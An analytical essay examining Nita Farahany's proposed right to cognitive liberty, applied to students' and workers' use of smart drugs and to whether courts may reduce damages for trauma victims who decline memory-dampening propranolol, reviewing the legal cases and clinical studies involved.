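# Nita Farahany on cognitive enhancement and the right to change one's own brain

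## What does Farahany mean by a right to self-determination over one's brain?

Cognitive liberty is a proposed human right to decide what happens in one's own brain and mind. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, has argued for it since 2012 and set it out in her book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023). Interviewers mostly ask her about one half of the right, which would keep employers, companies and governments from reading people's brain activity through wearable sensors. The other half is the freedom to change one's own brain, with a drug, a device or anything else, or to leave it as it is.

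### Where the term comes from

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Fighting for our cognitive liberty*, the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire, not Farahany, coined the phrase "cognitive liberty" because technology was getting better at monitoring and manipulating how people think. They were partners at the Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics, a nonprofit that Sententia directed. Sententia (2004), in *Neuroethical Considerations*, defined cognitive liberty as a right to think independently, to use the whole range of one's mind, and "to have autonomy over his or her own brain chemistry". Including brain chemistry meant that the right covered drugs from early on, both those a person might want and those a government might force on her. Sententia (2007) argued that the law should protect people's freedom to use neurotechnology that helps them, and should also protect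 those who want none of it, whom she called "the future Amish", from coercion.

Farahany came to the idea from criminal procedure. In Farahany and Grimm (2024), *The Battle for Your Brain*, an interview that shares its title with her book, she dates her own proposal to two 2012 law review articles. In them, she asked whether the US Constitution would stop the state from taking evidence from a defendant's brain, either as an unreasonable search or as forced self-incrimination, and concluded that existing doctrine probably would not. She told the Carnegie Council, on the day her book came out, that she had thought she coined the phrase until she found the Center's work.

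### From a value to a right

By 2014, Farahany had turned from suspects to patients. *The Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Farahany, 2014), a working paper she marked as not yet a draft, asks whether an assault victim should receive lower damages for her suffering if she declines a drug that might soften her memory of the attack. Farahany used the term "cognitive liberty" for what the victim would lose if the law pushed her towards taking the drug. She described it as a value that takes in our personal interests over our own brains. It includes the freedom to think and ruminate, the freedoms of self-access (finding out what is going on in one's own brain), self-alteration (changing one's own brain) and self-determination, and an autonomy that requires the individual's consent to any change in her brain.

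Farahany (2019), *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, the version published in the *Emory Law Journal*, calls the value a right. Lawrence (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites the article as the place where she introduces and defines that right before applying it to different parts of the law, including the privilege that lets judges keep their deliberations secret and the forced medication of prisoners to make them fit for trial. The change matters because a court can decide that other interests outweigh an interest, whereas anyone who overrides a right has to justify doing so.

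By 2023 Farahany defined cognitive liberty as "the right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences". Self-determination, previously one item on the list, was now the broader right that covered access and alteration. She told Grimm that people may change their brains to enhance or diminish them, and gave as examples a glass of wine and a decision to go to law school. Farahany is a lawyer, and I think she chose these examples deliberately. If a drink and a degree both change one's brain, then anyone who would forbid a pill has to explain what makes the pill different.

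Duke Science & Society's *The Cognitive Futures Lab*, the page of the group that carries on this work, now refers to self-determination over "our brains and mental processes". The change in wording seems to matter little.

Farahany uses "self-determination" for both the whole right and one of its three parts. It is clearer to call the whole right "cognitive liberty" and use "self-determination" only for the part, which is deciding for oneself whether to learn about one's own brain, alter it or leave it alone.

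### Three existing rights, updated

The other two parts of cognitive liberty are mental privacy and freedom of thought. Farahany wants all three recognized without a new treaty. She told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Nita Farahany on Ethics, Law, and Neurotechnology*, that the UN Human Rights Committee could do this. The committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and can publish a "general comment" on how states should interpret the treaty. A comment could declare that cognitive liberty is already implicit in rights that states have accepted.

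Farahany would have the committee state that the existing right to privacy includes mental privacy. Human rights bodies have applied freedom of thought mainly to religion and belief, and she would extend it to protect against the interception, manipulation and punishment of thoughts. In October 2021, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion, asked the General Assembly for a broader reading of that right, and Farahany worked with him on his report. Self-determination is currently a collective right. She would have the committee recognise an individual one, building on people's right to information about themselves and their control over their own bodies.

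Extending self-determination to the brain is a bigger change than recognising mental privacy. Mental privacy is a specific case of the right to privacy, which each person already holds, but the Covenant's article on self-determination gives "all peoples" a right to choose their political status. Reading it as an individual's right to take a pill changes both who holds the right and what it covers. Farahany acknowledged to Carroll that nobody has yet recognised an individual right to self-determination. The freedom to change one's own brain therefore rests on the part of cognitive liberty with the weakest basis in existing law.

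### Freedom to use and freedom from interference

Farahany told the Carnegie Council that cognitive liberty "is not just a right from; it is a right to". A right to be protected from interference with one's brain does not by itself include a right to change it, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a legislature forbids healthy adults to take a pill that improves memory, although good trials have found it safe and effective. In *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield mentions this kind of ban as a threat to the freedom to use. The ban stops adults from taking a pill they want, but it doesn't involve scanning anyone's brain, secretly drugging anyone or punishing anyone's thoughts. It leaves mental privacy intact, so a legislator could consistently support both the ban and the strictest possible law against brain surveillance.

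Many people hold that combination of views, or at least leave room for it. A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Neuroethics* (2017) treats freedom from outside coercion as clearly part of cognitive liberty, but attributes the right to use drugs on oneself only to "some". Farahany therefore needs a separate argument for the freedom to use drugs on oneself, because alarm about mind-reading employers does not justify it. She told the Carnegie Council that nothing is more fundamental to being human than one's own brain and mind, so speeding up, slowing down or modifying one's brain is as basic a freedom as there can be. This explains why the choice matters so much to the person making it, but does not yet settle what others may do when the choice goes badly.

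### The default rule and its exceptions

Farahany proposes what she calls the default rule, under which individuals could make decisions about their own brains without asking permission. A company or government that wanted to override those decisions would have to find a law that makes an exception. In a *Q&A* with Duke Law Magazine, she says this must be a bona fide legal exception, narrowly tailored to a specific purpose and justified by weighing the intrusion against the individual's interest. For brain monitoring at work, she also asks for an explicit law and a compelling societal interest, in a passage from her book that The New York Review of Books quotes.

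She gave Carroll the example of a commercial driver, whose employer might measure whether he is falling asleep, provided that it measures nothing else and cannot mine the recording for his moods or opinions. But a company that is hiring should not scan an applicant's brain if it can learn what it needs by listening to her reason aloud and the scan would add only that she is neurologically atypical.

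Both examples concern someone who wants data from another person's brain, but the rule extends fairly easily to changing one's own. An adult would not need permission to alter her brain, and a legislature that wanted to stop her would have to identify a strong interest and restrict her no more than that interest requires.

Farahany accepts that such interests exist. Of the three parts, she treats only freedom of thought as absolute, and she limits it to the core of thoughts and images in the mind. Mental privacy is a relative right, which courts may balance against the needs of society. She told Carroll that it might yield in a rare national security case, if there were compelling evidence about a particular person and no less intrusive way to get the information. She told the Carnegie Council that self-determination also "gives way to strong-enough societal interest", and she expects the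 usual military and security exceptions to apply.

### A right to diminish one's own mind

Farahany told Carroll that the right covers a choice to "break" one's brain as well as to improve it. She had in mind people who want to erase painful memories or treat depression that nothing else relieves. They are trying to get better by giving something up. The harder case is someone who dulls her mind because she likes it, or because she cannot stop.

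According to Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, a review of the book, Farahany thinks people may take drugs that dull their minds, provided that they respect other people's rights and liberties and still meet their duties to them. A parent whose heavy drug use leaves her unable to care for a dependent child has gone past that limit.

She also argues that governments overlook the harms of preventing drug use when they weigh the harms of drug use itself. Her example is prescription opioids, which she takes for chronic migraine. By her figures, only 8 to 12 percent of chronic pain patients on prescription opioids develop an addiction. She writes that the restrictive prescribing guidelines the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued in 2016 led to a "systemic undertreatment of pain" whose consequences are as devastating as addiction.

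The example illustrates her point about harms well. It gives weaker support to a right to diminish oneself, since a migraine patient takes an opioid to get her working mind back, and a doctor controls her access to the drug. A risk of around one in ten is also not small by the standards of ordinary medicine. Reason's reviewer thinks she should take the argument further. He says that she leaves out the users who turned to black-market drugs laced with fentanyl and died, and he holds that prohibition violates the cognitive liberty of recreational users who harm nobody else. Her own principle seems to imply the same conclusion about prohibition, at least for adults without dependants.

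### Is "harm to others" precise enough?

The neglectful parent example doesn't by itself settle where the limit on self-determination lies, because a parent's duty to a child is specific and the law already enforces it. A harder case is a man with no children who drinks until he loses his job. His sister pays his rent and a public hospital treats his liver, so he has cost other people a good deal without violating anyone's rights. If only other people's rights and his duties to them limit his self-determination, he may keep drinking. If any strong enough societal interest can limit it, a legislature can argue that he may not. Farahany uses both formulas, though they lead to different conclusions about much of what drug laws are for.

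Beyond the formulas, Farahany requires that laws be narrowly tailored, which helps decide some cases. A law against child neglect reaches only parents who fail their children, while a ban on the drug reaches everyone who takes it, so her test favours the neglect law. It also counts against blunt limits on opioids, because they affect the roughly nine in ten patients who would not have become addicted. But tailoring concerns how a state pursues an interest. It does not settle whether sparing an adult from his own addiction is a compelling interest, and Farahany leaves such questions to case-by-case judgment and democratic deliberation. That is reasonable, though it means the right settles fewer disputes than its name suggests.

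She is more confident that one person's cognitive liberty does not conflict with another's. "My right to cognitive liberty doesn't trade off with yours," she told Grimm. Crutchfield thinks strong versions of the right conflict constantly. He compares them to a property right so strict that a neighbour could not cook with the windows open, because the smell would trespass. He argues that people affect each other's brains all day by ordinary means, and he sees no morally relevant difference between those influences and the effects of drugs or devices. A strong right protecting one person's mind would therefore severely restrict what everyone else could do.

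His objection applies mainly to the protective half of cognitive liberty. It has less force against the freedom to change one's own brain, because someone who takes a pill alone at home does not enter anyone else's mind. Her use affects other people in a different way, when it makes abstaining harder for classmates or colleagues.

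## Should students and workers be free to take drugs to think better?

In 2011 Duke, Farahany's university, began to treat the use of smart drugs as cheating. These are prescription medicines, such as Adderall, Ritalin and modafinil, that healthy people take to work or study better. Students who took them without a prescription were already breaking Duke's drug policy, but according to The Duke Chronicle's *Conduct policy changes reflect drug abuse*, offenders usually only had to attend counselling or a treatment programme. A group of students who advised the university wanted a stronger deterrent, and a finding of academic dishonesty could damage an offender's academic reputation. Stephen Bryan, who ran the student conduct office, conceded that violations would be hard to prove, but said the students wanted "to at least symbolically make a statement".

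The rule seems to have changed little. Bryan later told the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, that he saw no sign of better behaviour (*Adderall abuse continues despite ban*). Duke kept the rule, and its guide *The Duke Community Standard 2023-2024* (2023) lists "the unauthorized use of prescription medication to enhance academic performance" as cheating, alongside plagiarism. The guide also calls "the opportunity for self-determination" an integral part of a student's education, meaning choices about courses, activities and conduct. Farahany holds that self-determination also covers a student's own brain, and she opposes such bans.

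### The 2015 debate

Farahany made her case on 2 November 2015, in a public debate at George Washington University. *College Students Should Be Allowed to Take Smart Drugs* (2015), the page of the organiser, Open to Debate, lists the neurologist Anjan Chatterjee as her partner and the philosopher Nicole Vincent and the neuroethicist Eric Racine as their opponents. The next day, she published excerpts from her opening speech as *Colleges Should Allow Students to Take Smart Drugs* (2015) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog that The Washington Post carried at the time.

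Farahany argued that students are moral agents, so colleges should inform them about the drugs and let them decide. She wrote that colleges that ban the drugs tell students what to think and leave them poorly prepared for life after college. She also expected bans to drive use underground, and gave the example of an Indiana school district where pupils traded salt, pepper and sugar after a federal law restricted cafeteria food. She asked readers to imagine the regular drug tests a college would need to enforce a ban.

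She also argued that better brain function is a social good. People already change their brains with coffee, exercise, music lessons and SAT classes. If a pill let students study longer and better, some of them might cure cancer, and everyone would benefit from scientists, factory workers and truck drivers who could concentrate.

Before the debate, 27 percent of the audience supported the motion, 44 percent opposed it and 29 percent were undecided. Afterwards, as Morris reported in *Are Smart Drugs Good for College Students?*, 59 percent supported it and 33 percent opposed it. The vote measures how well each side persuaded that audience. Farahany wrote that there were good arguments on both sides and that ethical concerns might affect how, when and to what extent colleges should allow the drugs. She presented the text of her speech as "an opening argument to a more comprehensive debate".

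Outside the debate, in her 2023 book, Farahany still says that we ought to celebrate smart drugs to the extent that they improve attention or memory. She now bases this claim on the right to self-determination over one's brain, which the debate excerpts never mention by name. She also replies to objections about cheating, coercion and unequal access.

A college can grant only part of this freedom. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely and colleagues wrote in 2008 that American students who buy and sell Adderall commit crimes punishable by prison. If Duke deleted its cheating clause, a student who bought a classmate's pills would still be breaking the law. They wanted society to give healthy people access to enhancers while managing the risks, but made this conditional on further research and new regulation. Farahany set no such condition in her debate speech, though she assumed that the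 drugs work.

### Is it cheating?

The Duke Chronicle's *Duke and dope* (2016) compared taking drugs for better grades to peeking over a neighbour's shoulder. Several universities, including Duke, have compared it to doping in sport. Farahany answers in her book that games are artificial systems defined by their rules. An athlete who takes a banned drug breaks those rules and so deserves to lose her medal. Life is not a game of this kind, and Farahany thinks self-determination matters far more than any game. At the debate, she was inclined to let professional athletes use more drugs too, according to Soave's *Why Banning Smart Drugs for College Students Is Impossible, Evil* (2015). That is consistent with her view, since a sport can change its rules.

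An exam, however, is more like a game than like life. The college sets a time limit, forbids notes and decides what counts as a good answer. By Farahany's own test, a student who takes a drug that Duke's rules forbid is cheating, just as a cyclist who takes steroids in a race is. She therefore has to show that Duke's rule is bad, and whether it is depends on what the exam is for.

On a pharmacology exam where the top fifth of the class gets an A, a pill that raises every student's score by five points changes nobody's rank or grade. Class rank is a positional good, meaning its value to one student depends on others having less of it, so a pill that everyone takes cannot give the class more of it. The students gain nothing lasting if the pill only sharpened their attention during the exam, but if it helped them learn more about drug interactions, that knowledge will be useful to their patients.

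If only half the class takes the pill, those students move up and the others move down, just as they would if half the class hired tutors. This looks unfair, but Soave asks on what grounds a college could allow tutors and forbid the drugs. If the pill helps students learn, safety is the only good reason. If it only helps them on exam day, the comparison with doping is reasonable, because the exam no longer accurately measures what they know. Duke's clause covers both uses, but Farahany's reply works only for studying, not for the exam itself.

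### Pressure from other people's use

Vincent was worried about people who would rather not take the drugs. She argued that if the drugs gave users an edge, everyone else would have to take them to keep up. Farahany uses the term "implicit coercion" for this pressure to take an enhancer because others do, even though no one orders it. Morris reports that Vincent feared most for low-income workers, who might feel they had to take the drugs to work 20-hour days. Vincent had lived in six countries and thought people worked hardest in the United States. She doubted that Americans would use the time they saved to see their families. In *Put down the smart drugs*, Vincent and Jane ask what would happen if enhancement became "a socially and legally enforced responsibility".

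Farahany replies with "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that makes clever, beautiful and athletic people wear handicaps so that nobody is better than anyone else. She thinks a government that banned enhancers to prevent implicit coercion would be doing much the same. She writes that the government's role is to enable people to flourish, not "to make all our capabilities equal".

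This is a good reply to someone who wants everyone to be equally able, but Vincent was asking for something else. Suppose a warehouse worker's colleagues take modafinil and work double shifts, and her manager raises the quota to match their output. Nobody orders her to take anything, but she will lose her job if she doesn't. She objects to needing a drug for a job she used to do well without one, not to her colleagues' abilities.

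Even so, a ban is a poor way to help her. A legal limit on working hours would protect her whatever her colleagues took, and it would leave a graduate student free to take the same pill at home. It would also meet Farahany's demand for narrow tailoring much better than a ban. Erler (2020), in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, also rejects the claim that society should stop enhancement from becoming something employers expect. He distinguishes this expectation from compulsion and from most direct coercion. Farahany would have a stronger answer to Vincent if she combined that distinction with labour law and left Vonnegut out.

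Research can partly answer how strong the pressure to take enhancers would be. Farahany writes in her book that a 2014 study of German students found people "no more willing" to take enhancers when others do, though they avoid them when others disapprove. A critic in The New York Review of Books objected that the study had found people more willing to take them when others do.

The critic is right about peer use. In *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs* (2014), Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues asked 2,877 students at four universities to read about a student who was considering a prescription drug to help her memorise material for an exam. The students rated how willing they would be to take the drug if they were in her position, from 0 to 9. The researchers randomly varied the details, including how many of her friends used such drugs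 and how strongly people would criticise her. Willingness was about 29 percent higher when half her friends used them than when none did, and 32 percent higher when all of them did. Very strong criticism lowered it by about 29 percent, so Farahany is right about disapproval. She may have confused peer use with another detail, since other people's suggestions to try the drug made no difference.

The effect of peer use was still small in absolute terms. About 65 percent of the students firmly refused the drug, and the average rating was only about 1, so an increase of a third raised it by a fraction of a point. The drug in the story could also cause depression, and students may behave differently when a real exam is approaching. The study supports Vincent's claim that other people's use creates pressure, but gives little support to her prediction that everyone would have to give in.

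### Equal access and unequal effects

Farahany argues in her book that brain-altering substances should be equally available to everyone. She had served on the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which in 2015 recommended fair access to any enhancers that prove safe and beneficial. A critic in The New York Review of Books asks how equal access would work. Insurers might pay for the drugs, or pharmacies might sell them to healthy students without a prescription. The critic adds that equal access would not give everyone the same advantage, because the drugs affect people differently.

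Chatterjee treated the same fact as a point in the drugs' favour. He told the audience that people with weaker working memory seem to improve more, so the drugs might narrow the gap. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (2025), a review, also describes the largest gains in people who start with low performance. Unequal effects are not unfair in themselves. Farahany compared smart drugs to glasses, which do nothing for people who already see well.

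Access is the more serious problem. Chatterjee said that a pill costs about as much as a latte, and a doctoral student in the audience objected that one in five American children faces hunger. Chatterjee also recalled that people once feared schools would use Ritalin to control poor children, but said it is now common in affluent schools and rare in poor ones. If he is right about who benefits and who has the drugs, leaving people free to buy them will not narrow the gap. Farahany's call for equal availability needs a public programme, because a freedom to take drugs does not by itself require anyone to supply them.

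### Do the drugs work in healthy people?

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* (2018), Weyandt, White and colleagues gave 13 healthy students 30 mg of Adderall on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them which was which. On Adderall the students' attention was steadier, but they remembered slightly fewer digits and read no better. The drug had large effects on their mood, heart rate and blood pressure. With 13 people, the researchers had only a 17 percent chance of detecting a small benefit. Their evidence that Adderall harms memory is also weak. They used a one-sided test designed to look for improvement, and the result would miss the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test.

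In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues used a task closer to difficult everyday decisions. Forty people had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. Each person did this in four sessions, after taking methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. On the drugs they found the best solution about as often as on the placebo, roughly half the time, but the average value of their knapsacks was slightly lower. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine made people spend longer and move more items, and on all three drugs each move added less value. People who made better-than-average moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. This result is awkward for Farahany's use of "Harrison Bergeron", because the drugs held back the most able people.

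Neither experiment included an exam. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) ran what they describe as the first that did, reported in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. They had 75 healthy students in Maastricht study four short texts for 35 minutes and answer 60 questions about them a day later. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying and averaged 6.6 out of ten, another took it before the exam and averaged 7.0, and a third took only placebos and averaged 6.4. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. With only about 25 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the exam didn't count toward anyone's degree. Still, it is the most direct test of what students hope the drug will do.

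Brain research may explain why students believe in the drugs anyway. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* that the medicines act on systems that keep people awake and make tasks feel rewarding. A student on Adderall may therefore work longer and enjoy it more without learning more per hour.

The evidence is better for people who are short of sleep. *Sleep deprivation* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 400 mg of modafinil significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake, and another in which the drug helped sleep-deprived pilots stay alert and judge risks. But repeated doses may not prevent performance from declining during long periods without sleep, and may make people overconfident. Side effects include headache and nausea.

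*Prescribing Practices, Motivations, and Behaviors Contributing to Prescription Stimulant Misuse* (2026) lists irritability, loss of appetite, raised blood pressure and insomnia among the stimulants' short-term effects. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the drugs increase the risk of heart disease. US law places them in Schedule II, for drugs with a medical use and a significant risk of misuse, so Farahany's comparison with contraband salt is only partly apt.

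Use is also less common than she suggested. In her speech she cited polls in which one in five respondents, and at least one in three incoming college students, had used smart drugs. Abrams (2026), describing an evidence review from the University of Southern California, reports that misuse of ADHD stimulants among American adults under 30 fell from 7.5 percent in 2016 to 3.7 percent in 2023. *Beyond attention* (2026) cites an earlier global survey in which use for cognitive enhancement had risen from 5 to 14 percent, but also says that US estimates range from 2.1 to 58.7 percent depending on who was asked. The surveys cover different drugs, countries and motives. For the United States, the recent fall is the better evidence, and it weakens the claim that colleges must accept a habit they cannot stop.

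### Which arguments need the drugs to work?

Farahany's argument from social benefit depends on the drugs working, as she acknowledges when she says we should celebrate smart drugs "to the extent" that they improve our minds. For rested, healthy students, the improvement currently looks small. If Adderall only makes them feel more productive, society doesn't benefit. The argument is stronger for a surgeon or a pilot at the end of a long night, though more sleep would often be the better remedy.

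Farahany's argument from moral agency doesn't depend on whether the drugs work. Adults are free to buy useless vitamins, and a right to decide about one's own brain would mean little if it covered only wise decisions. But she also wants colleges to inform students, and to do that honestly they would now have to say that Ritalin probably won't raise students' grades and may keep them awake. That advice might discourage more students from taking it than Duke's rule did.

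If the drugs don't raise grades, users have no unfair advantage, and Duke has little reason to call them cheats. Duke should then worry about their health, which Steve Nowicki, the dean of undergraduate education, said in 2011 concerned him more than the cheating did. The objection about implicit coercion still applies, because a student who believes her classmates have an edge will feel pressure to take the drugs even if she is wrong.

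### What may an employer ask?

In her 2015 essay, Farahany asked why we should not want factory workers and truck drivers to work "with better concentration and less drowsiness". This is a reason to let them take smart drugs, but she did not say whether their employers could require them to. Reviews of the book in Reason and The New York Review of Books don't mention any view of hers on the matter either. Her default rule implies that a company would need a specific legal exception to make modafinil a condition of employment, because it would be overriding its workers' decisions about their own brains.

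The rule is less clear about encouragement. Suppose a bus company offers its night drivers free modafinil and a bonus for extra shifts. Each driver can refuse, so the company has not obviously overridden anyone's decision. A recommendation alone might have little effect, because Sattler and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5.7 percent of respondents said they would take enhancers if an employer recommended them. A bonus is more persuasive, particularly to a driver who is behind on her rent. It would also encourage her to rely on the drug through repeated nights of poor sleep, and the drug may then leave her overconfident about her driving. Her passengers would share that risk without agreeing to it, so even on Farahany's account the state could stop the company from making the offer.

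## May people weaken their traumatic memories, and may the law expect them to?

Farahany opens her 2019 article, *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, with a woman who arrives at an emergency room a few hours after a sexual assault. Her doctor could offer her propranolol, a blood pressure drug that might weaken the fear attached to her memory of the attack. Farahany writes that the woman should surely be free to take the drug if it is safe. Her main concern, as in her 2014 draft, is whether declining it should reduce the damages the woman can later win from her attacker. A court would reduce the damages if he had stabbed her and she had refused reasonable treatment for the wound.

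Memory dampening means weakening the emotional force of a memory, usually while leaving its factual content intact. American doctors may already prescribe propranolol for this purpose. In *Therapeutic Forgetting*, the law professor Adam Kolber (2006) explains that once regulators have approved a drug for one condition, doctors may generally prescribe it for others. A patient who wants propranolol to dampen a memory therefore faces few legal obstacles. The legal consequences of refusing it are less clear.

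### How a drug could soften a memory

A new memory is fragile until it settles into long-term storage, a process called consolidation. As Farahany describes it in her 2014 draft, a part of the brain called the hippocampus first holds the memory temporarily. Over the next day or two, the brain makes new proteins that strengthen the connections between neurons, and the memory moves into long-term storage in the cortex.

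Frightening events tend to leave strong memories because the body releases stress hormones such as adrenaline. The amygdala, a part of the brain, helps those hormones strengthen the memory. The drug propranolol stops noradrenaline, a related hormone, from binding to its receptors there. The patient would still remember what happened, but fear would not make the memory stronger. Early research suggested that she would have to start taking the drug within about six hours of the event.

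Kolber describes a 1994 experiment that tested this idea. Volunteers took propranolol or a placebo an hour before watching slides. Some heard a dull story about a boy who visits a hospital and watches a disaster drill. Others saw the same slides but heard that a car had critically injured the boy. A week later, among people who heard about the accident, those who had taken propranolol remembered fewer slides and answered factual questions less accurately than those who had taken the placebo. The drug made no difference among people who heard the dull story.

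The drug seems to have removed the advantage that emotion gives to memory. But the volunteers who took it also lost facts, so dampening may affect the factual content of a memory more than its definition suggests. They took the drug beforehand, whereas an assault victim would take it afterwards, and Kolber found little evidence about how much it affects the facts in a memory that has already begun to form.

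Erasing a memory is more drastic than weakening it. Electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression by passing a current through the brain, can permanently damage memories of the preceding days and weeks. Farahany distinguishes it from newer methods that aim to remove the pain of a memory but keep the facts. She is less careful in the 2019 article, where she writes that neuroscience already lets people erase all or part of a memory, which propranolol does not do.

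Researchers have also tried to weaken older memories. When someone recalls an event, the memory becomes fragile again and the brain has to store it a second time, a process called reconsolidation. A patient could take propranolol, deliberately recall the event, and perhaps store a weaker version. This would free her from the six-hour limit, so she could wait to see whether she developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) before deciding whether to take the drug.

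### Who pays for suffering that a victim could have avoided?

Under the tort rule of avoidable consequences, an injured person cannot recover damages for harm she could have prevented with reasonable care. Lawyers often call this a duty to mitigate, which is slightly misleading because nobody can force her to accept treatment or sue her for refusing it. Refusing only reduces the damages she can recover. In her draft, Farahany gives the usual justification that society gains when injuries cost less, and that the injured person is often best placed to stop an injury from getting worse.

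Suppose the assault will cause the woman 100,000 dollars in emotional harm if she declines propranolol and 40,000 dollars if she takes it. If she takes it, her attacker owes her 40,000 dollars plus the reasonable cost of the treatment. If she declines, 60,000 dollars of the harm was avoidable, and someone has to bear that loss.

If the rule covers emotional harm and a jury finds her refusal unreasonable, the attacker pays 40,000 dollars and she bears the other 60,000. He pays the full 100,000 if the rule doesn't cover emotional harm, or if it does but the jury thinks she had good reason to refuse. A court can therefore protect her without exempting emotional harm from the rule, and most courts that have protected such plaintiffs seem to have done so this way.

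### How courts have treated refusals

A flight attendant who survived an airliner crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued the United States for his injuries, including PTSD. The government argued that he had failed to mitigate his damages because he would not take antidepressants. In 1997 a federal court disagreed. According to the notes in Farahany's draft, the judge called the attendant's decision "not a wholly unreasonable choice" and attributed it to the self-reliance that had brought him so far in his recovery. But the judge also noted that the attendant had made major efforts in other ways, and limited the ruling to the circumstances of the case.

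Kolber describes similar decisions. A man wrongly told that he was HIV-positive saw a psychiatrist but refused medication, and the court did not reduce his damages. Another plaintiff kept his damages after refusing psychiatric drugs that had side effects. But in 1981 a New York court reduced a rape victim's damages because she had not followed her psychologist's advice to continue treatment after moving to a new city. In 1995 a federal court in Washington reduced a woman's award for future lost pay after specialists said that a drug such as Prozac would probably allow her to return to work within four to six months.

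Farahany describes the courts as deeply ambivalent. Some have found a duty to mitigate emotional distress without explaining what it requires, while others have appealed to autonomy and self-determination. The decisions are easier to reconcile than her description suggests. The plaintiffs who kept their damages were all doing something about their distress, whereas the rape victim in New York had stopped treatment. A court could require a reasonable effort to recover and leave the choice of method to the plaintiff. Only the Washington case clearly penalised someone for not taking a particular kind of drug.

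Kolber expects that as treatments improve, courts may become less generous to plaintiffs who refuse them, because refusing will look less reasonable. A plaintiff would then need to do more than argue that her refusal was not wholly unreasonable.

### One right to take the drug and to refuse it

Farahany looks for that argument in cognitive liberty. In the abstract of the published article, she writes that the right resolves the confusion over avoidable consequences. Cognitive liberty covers both altering one's own brain and refusing to have it altered, so it protects the woman's decision either way. A state that banned propranolol for trauma victims would interfere with that decision, and so would a hospital that gave her the drug without asking.

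Reducing her damages is a subtler kind of pressure, because she may still refuse but loses 60,000 dollars if she does. Kolber expects that insurers could create similar pressure by covering a pill more generously than psychotherapy, leading patients to dampen memories they would rather have worked through with a therapist. The pressure in the assault case is also unfair in a way that the insurer's is not, because the attacker forced the choice on her and then saves money if she refuses.

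Still, a right to refuse treatment does not automatically include a right to have someone else pay for the consequences. Kolber points to Jehovah's Witnesses who decline surgery after an accident. The US Constitution protects their religious freedom, yet most courts deny them damages for harm that a reasonable person without their beliefs would have avoided. If an established constitutional right does not protect a plaintiff's damages, a proposed right to cognitive liberty may not either.

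One could reply that the religious cases are wrong, as a comment in the Yale Law Journal argued in 1978. One could also reply that dampening a memory could change what an assault means to the victim, whereas hip surgery doesn't change how a patient understands her accident. The second reply seems right, and it explains why a jury might reasonably hesitate to penalise the victim for refusing.

But it is hard to say how much the right should exempt. In her draft, Farahany also cites research in which playing the video game Tetris within four hours of an upsetting experience reduced later flashbacks. Tetris is cheap and has no obvious side effects. If pressure to change one's brain is the problem, a court should not reduce a plaintiff's damages for refusing to play it. The same would apply to psychotherapy, and even to exercises that help someone with a head injury learn to walk again, because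 all of them change the brain. Farahany's very broad idea of what counts as changing one's brain helps her defend smart drugs, but here it could exempt plaintiffs from most of the rule.

A more modest use of the right would work better. Courts could keep the test of reasonableness but count a plaintiff's wish to keep her memory as a good reason for refusing to weaken it, instead of asking what someone without that wish would have done. Kolber quotes a mother whose two teenage sons died after a speeding patrol car hit their car. She wanted to keep every detail, partly for the manslaughter trial and partly because she feared losing good memories of her sons along with the painful ones. He also quotes a woman with severe PTSD who would have given almost anything to be rid of her flashbacks. Neither woman is unreasonable. A jury that accepted this could award the woman in Farahany's case the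 full $100,000 and still reduce the damages of someone who had made no effort to recover and had no reason for not trying.

### Does propranolol work well enough for this to matter?

Farahany writes in the draft that several studies have confirmed that propranolol substantially reduces PTSD when patients take it within six hours. Her footnote describes two. In the first, a small randomised trial, 18 percent of patients on propranolol developed PTSD, compared with 30 percent on a placebo. The second, which was not randomised, had similar results.

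In Kolber's more detailed account of this research, the psychiatrist Roger Pitman and his colleagues recruited emergency room patients in Massachusetts in 2002, most of whom had been in road accidents. The patients took 40 mg doses of propranolol or a placebo for less than three weeks, and the researchers tested them a month after the trauma. Many patients dropped out, and a French study the following year had no placebo group. Kolber, who was hopeful about the drug, wrote that both studies were too small to support statistically meaningful conclusions, so "confirmed" was too strong a word. Later researchers have found the effects hard to replicate, and some have turned to other ways of altering memories.

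Even if the first trial's result were exactly right, it would give the attacker a weak defence. The drug would reduce the number of patients who develop PTSD from 30 in 100 to 18, sparing 12 of the 30. If a woman declined it and then developed PTSD, there would be about a 40 percent chance that the drug would have prevented it. That is too low, because a defendant in a civil case normally has to prove it more likely than not that the plaintiff could have avoided the harm.

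The victim would also have to decide within hours, before anyone could tell whether she would become ill. Farahany says about a third of rape victims develop PTSD, so most who took the drug would risk side effects such as sedation and difficulty concentrating to prevent an illness they would not have developed anyway. Pitman also thought propranolol might weaken happy memories. Farahany asks "would anyone reasonably refuse the drug?", and given this evidence, plenty of people reasonably would.

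If propranolol works poorly, Farahany's argument loses the example that made it seem urgent. The woman can keep her damages under the ordinary test of reasonableness, without a new right. The principle still matters because plaintiffs already refuse antidepressants and psychotherapy, and the Washington case shows that refusing can cost them money. It would matter most if researchers developed a reliable treatment that worked when a patient recalled the event. She would then know that she had PTSD and have time to think, so a defendant could more easily call her refusal unreasonable.

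### Would a softened memory be a false one?

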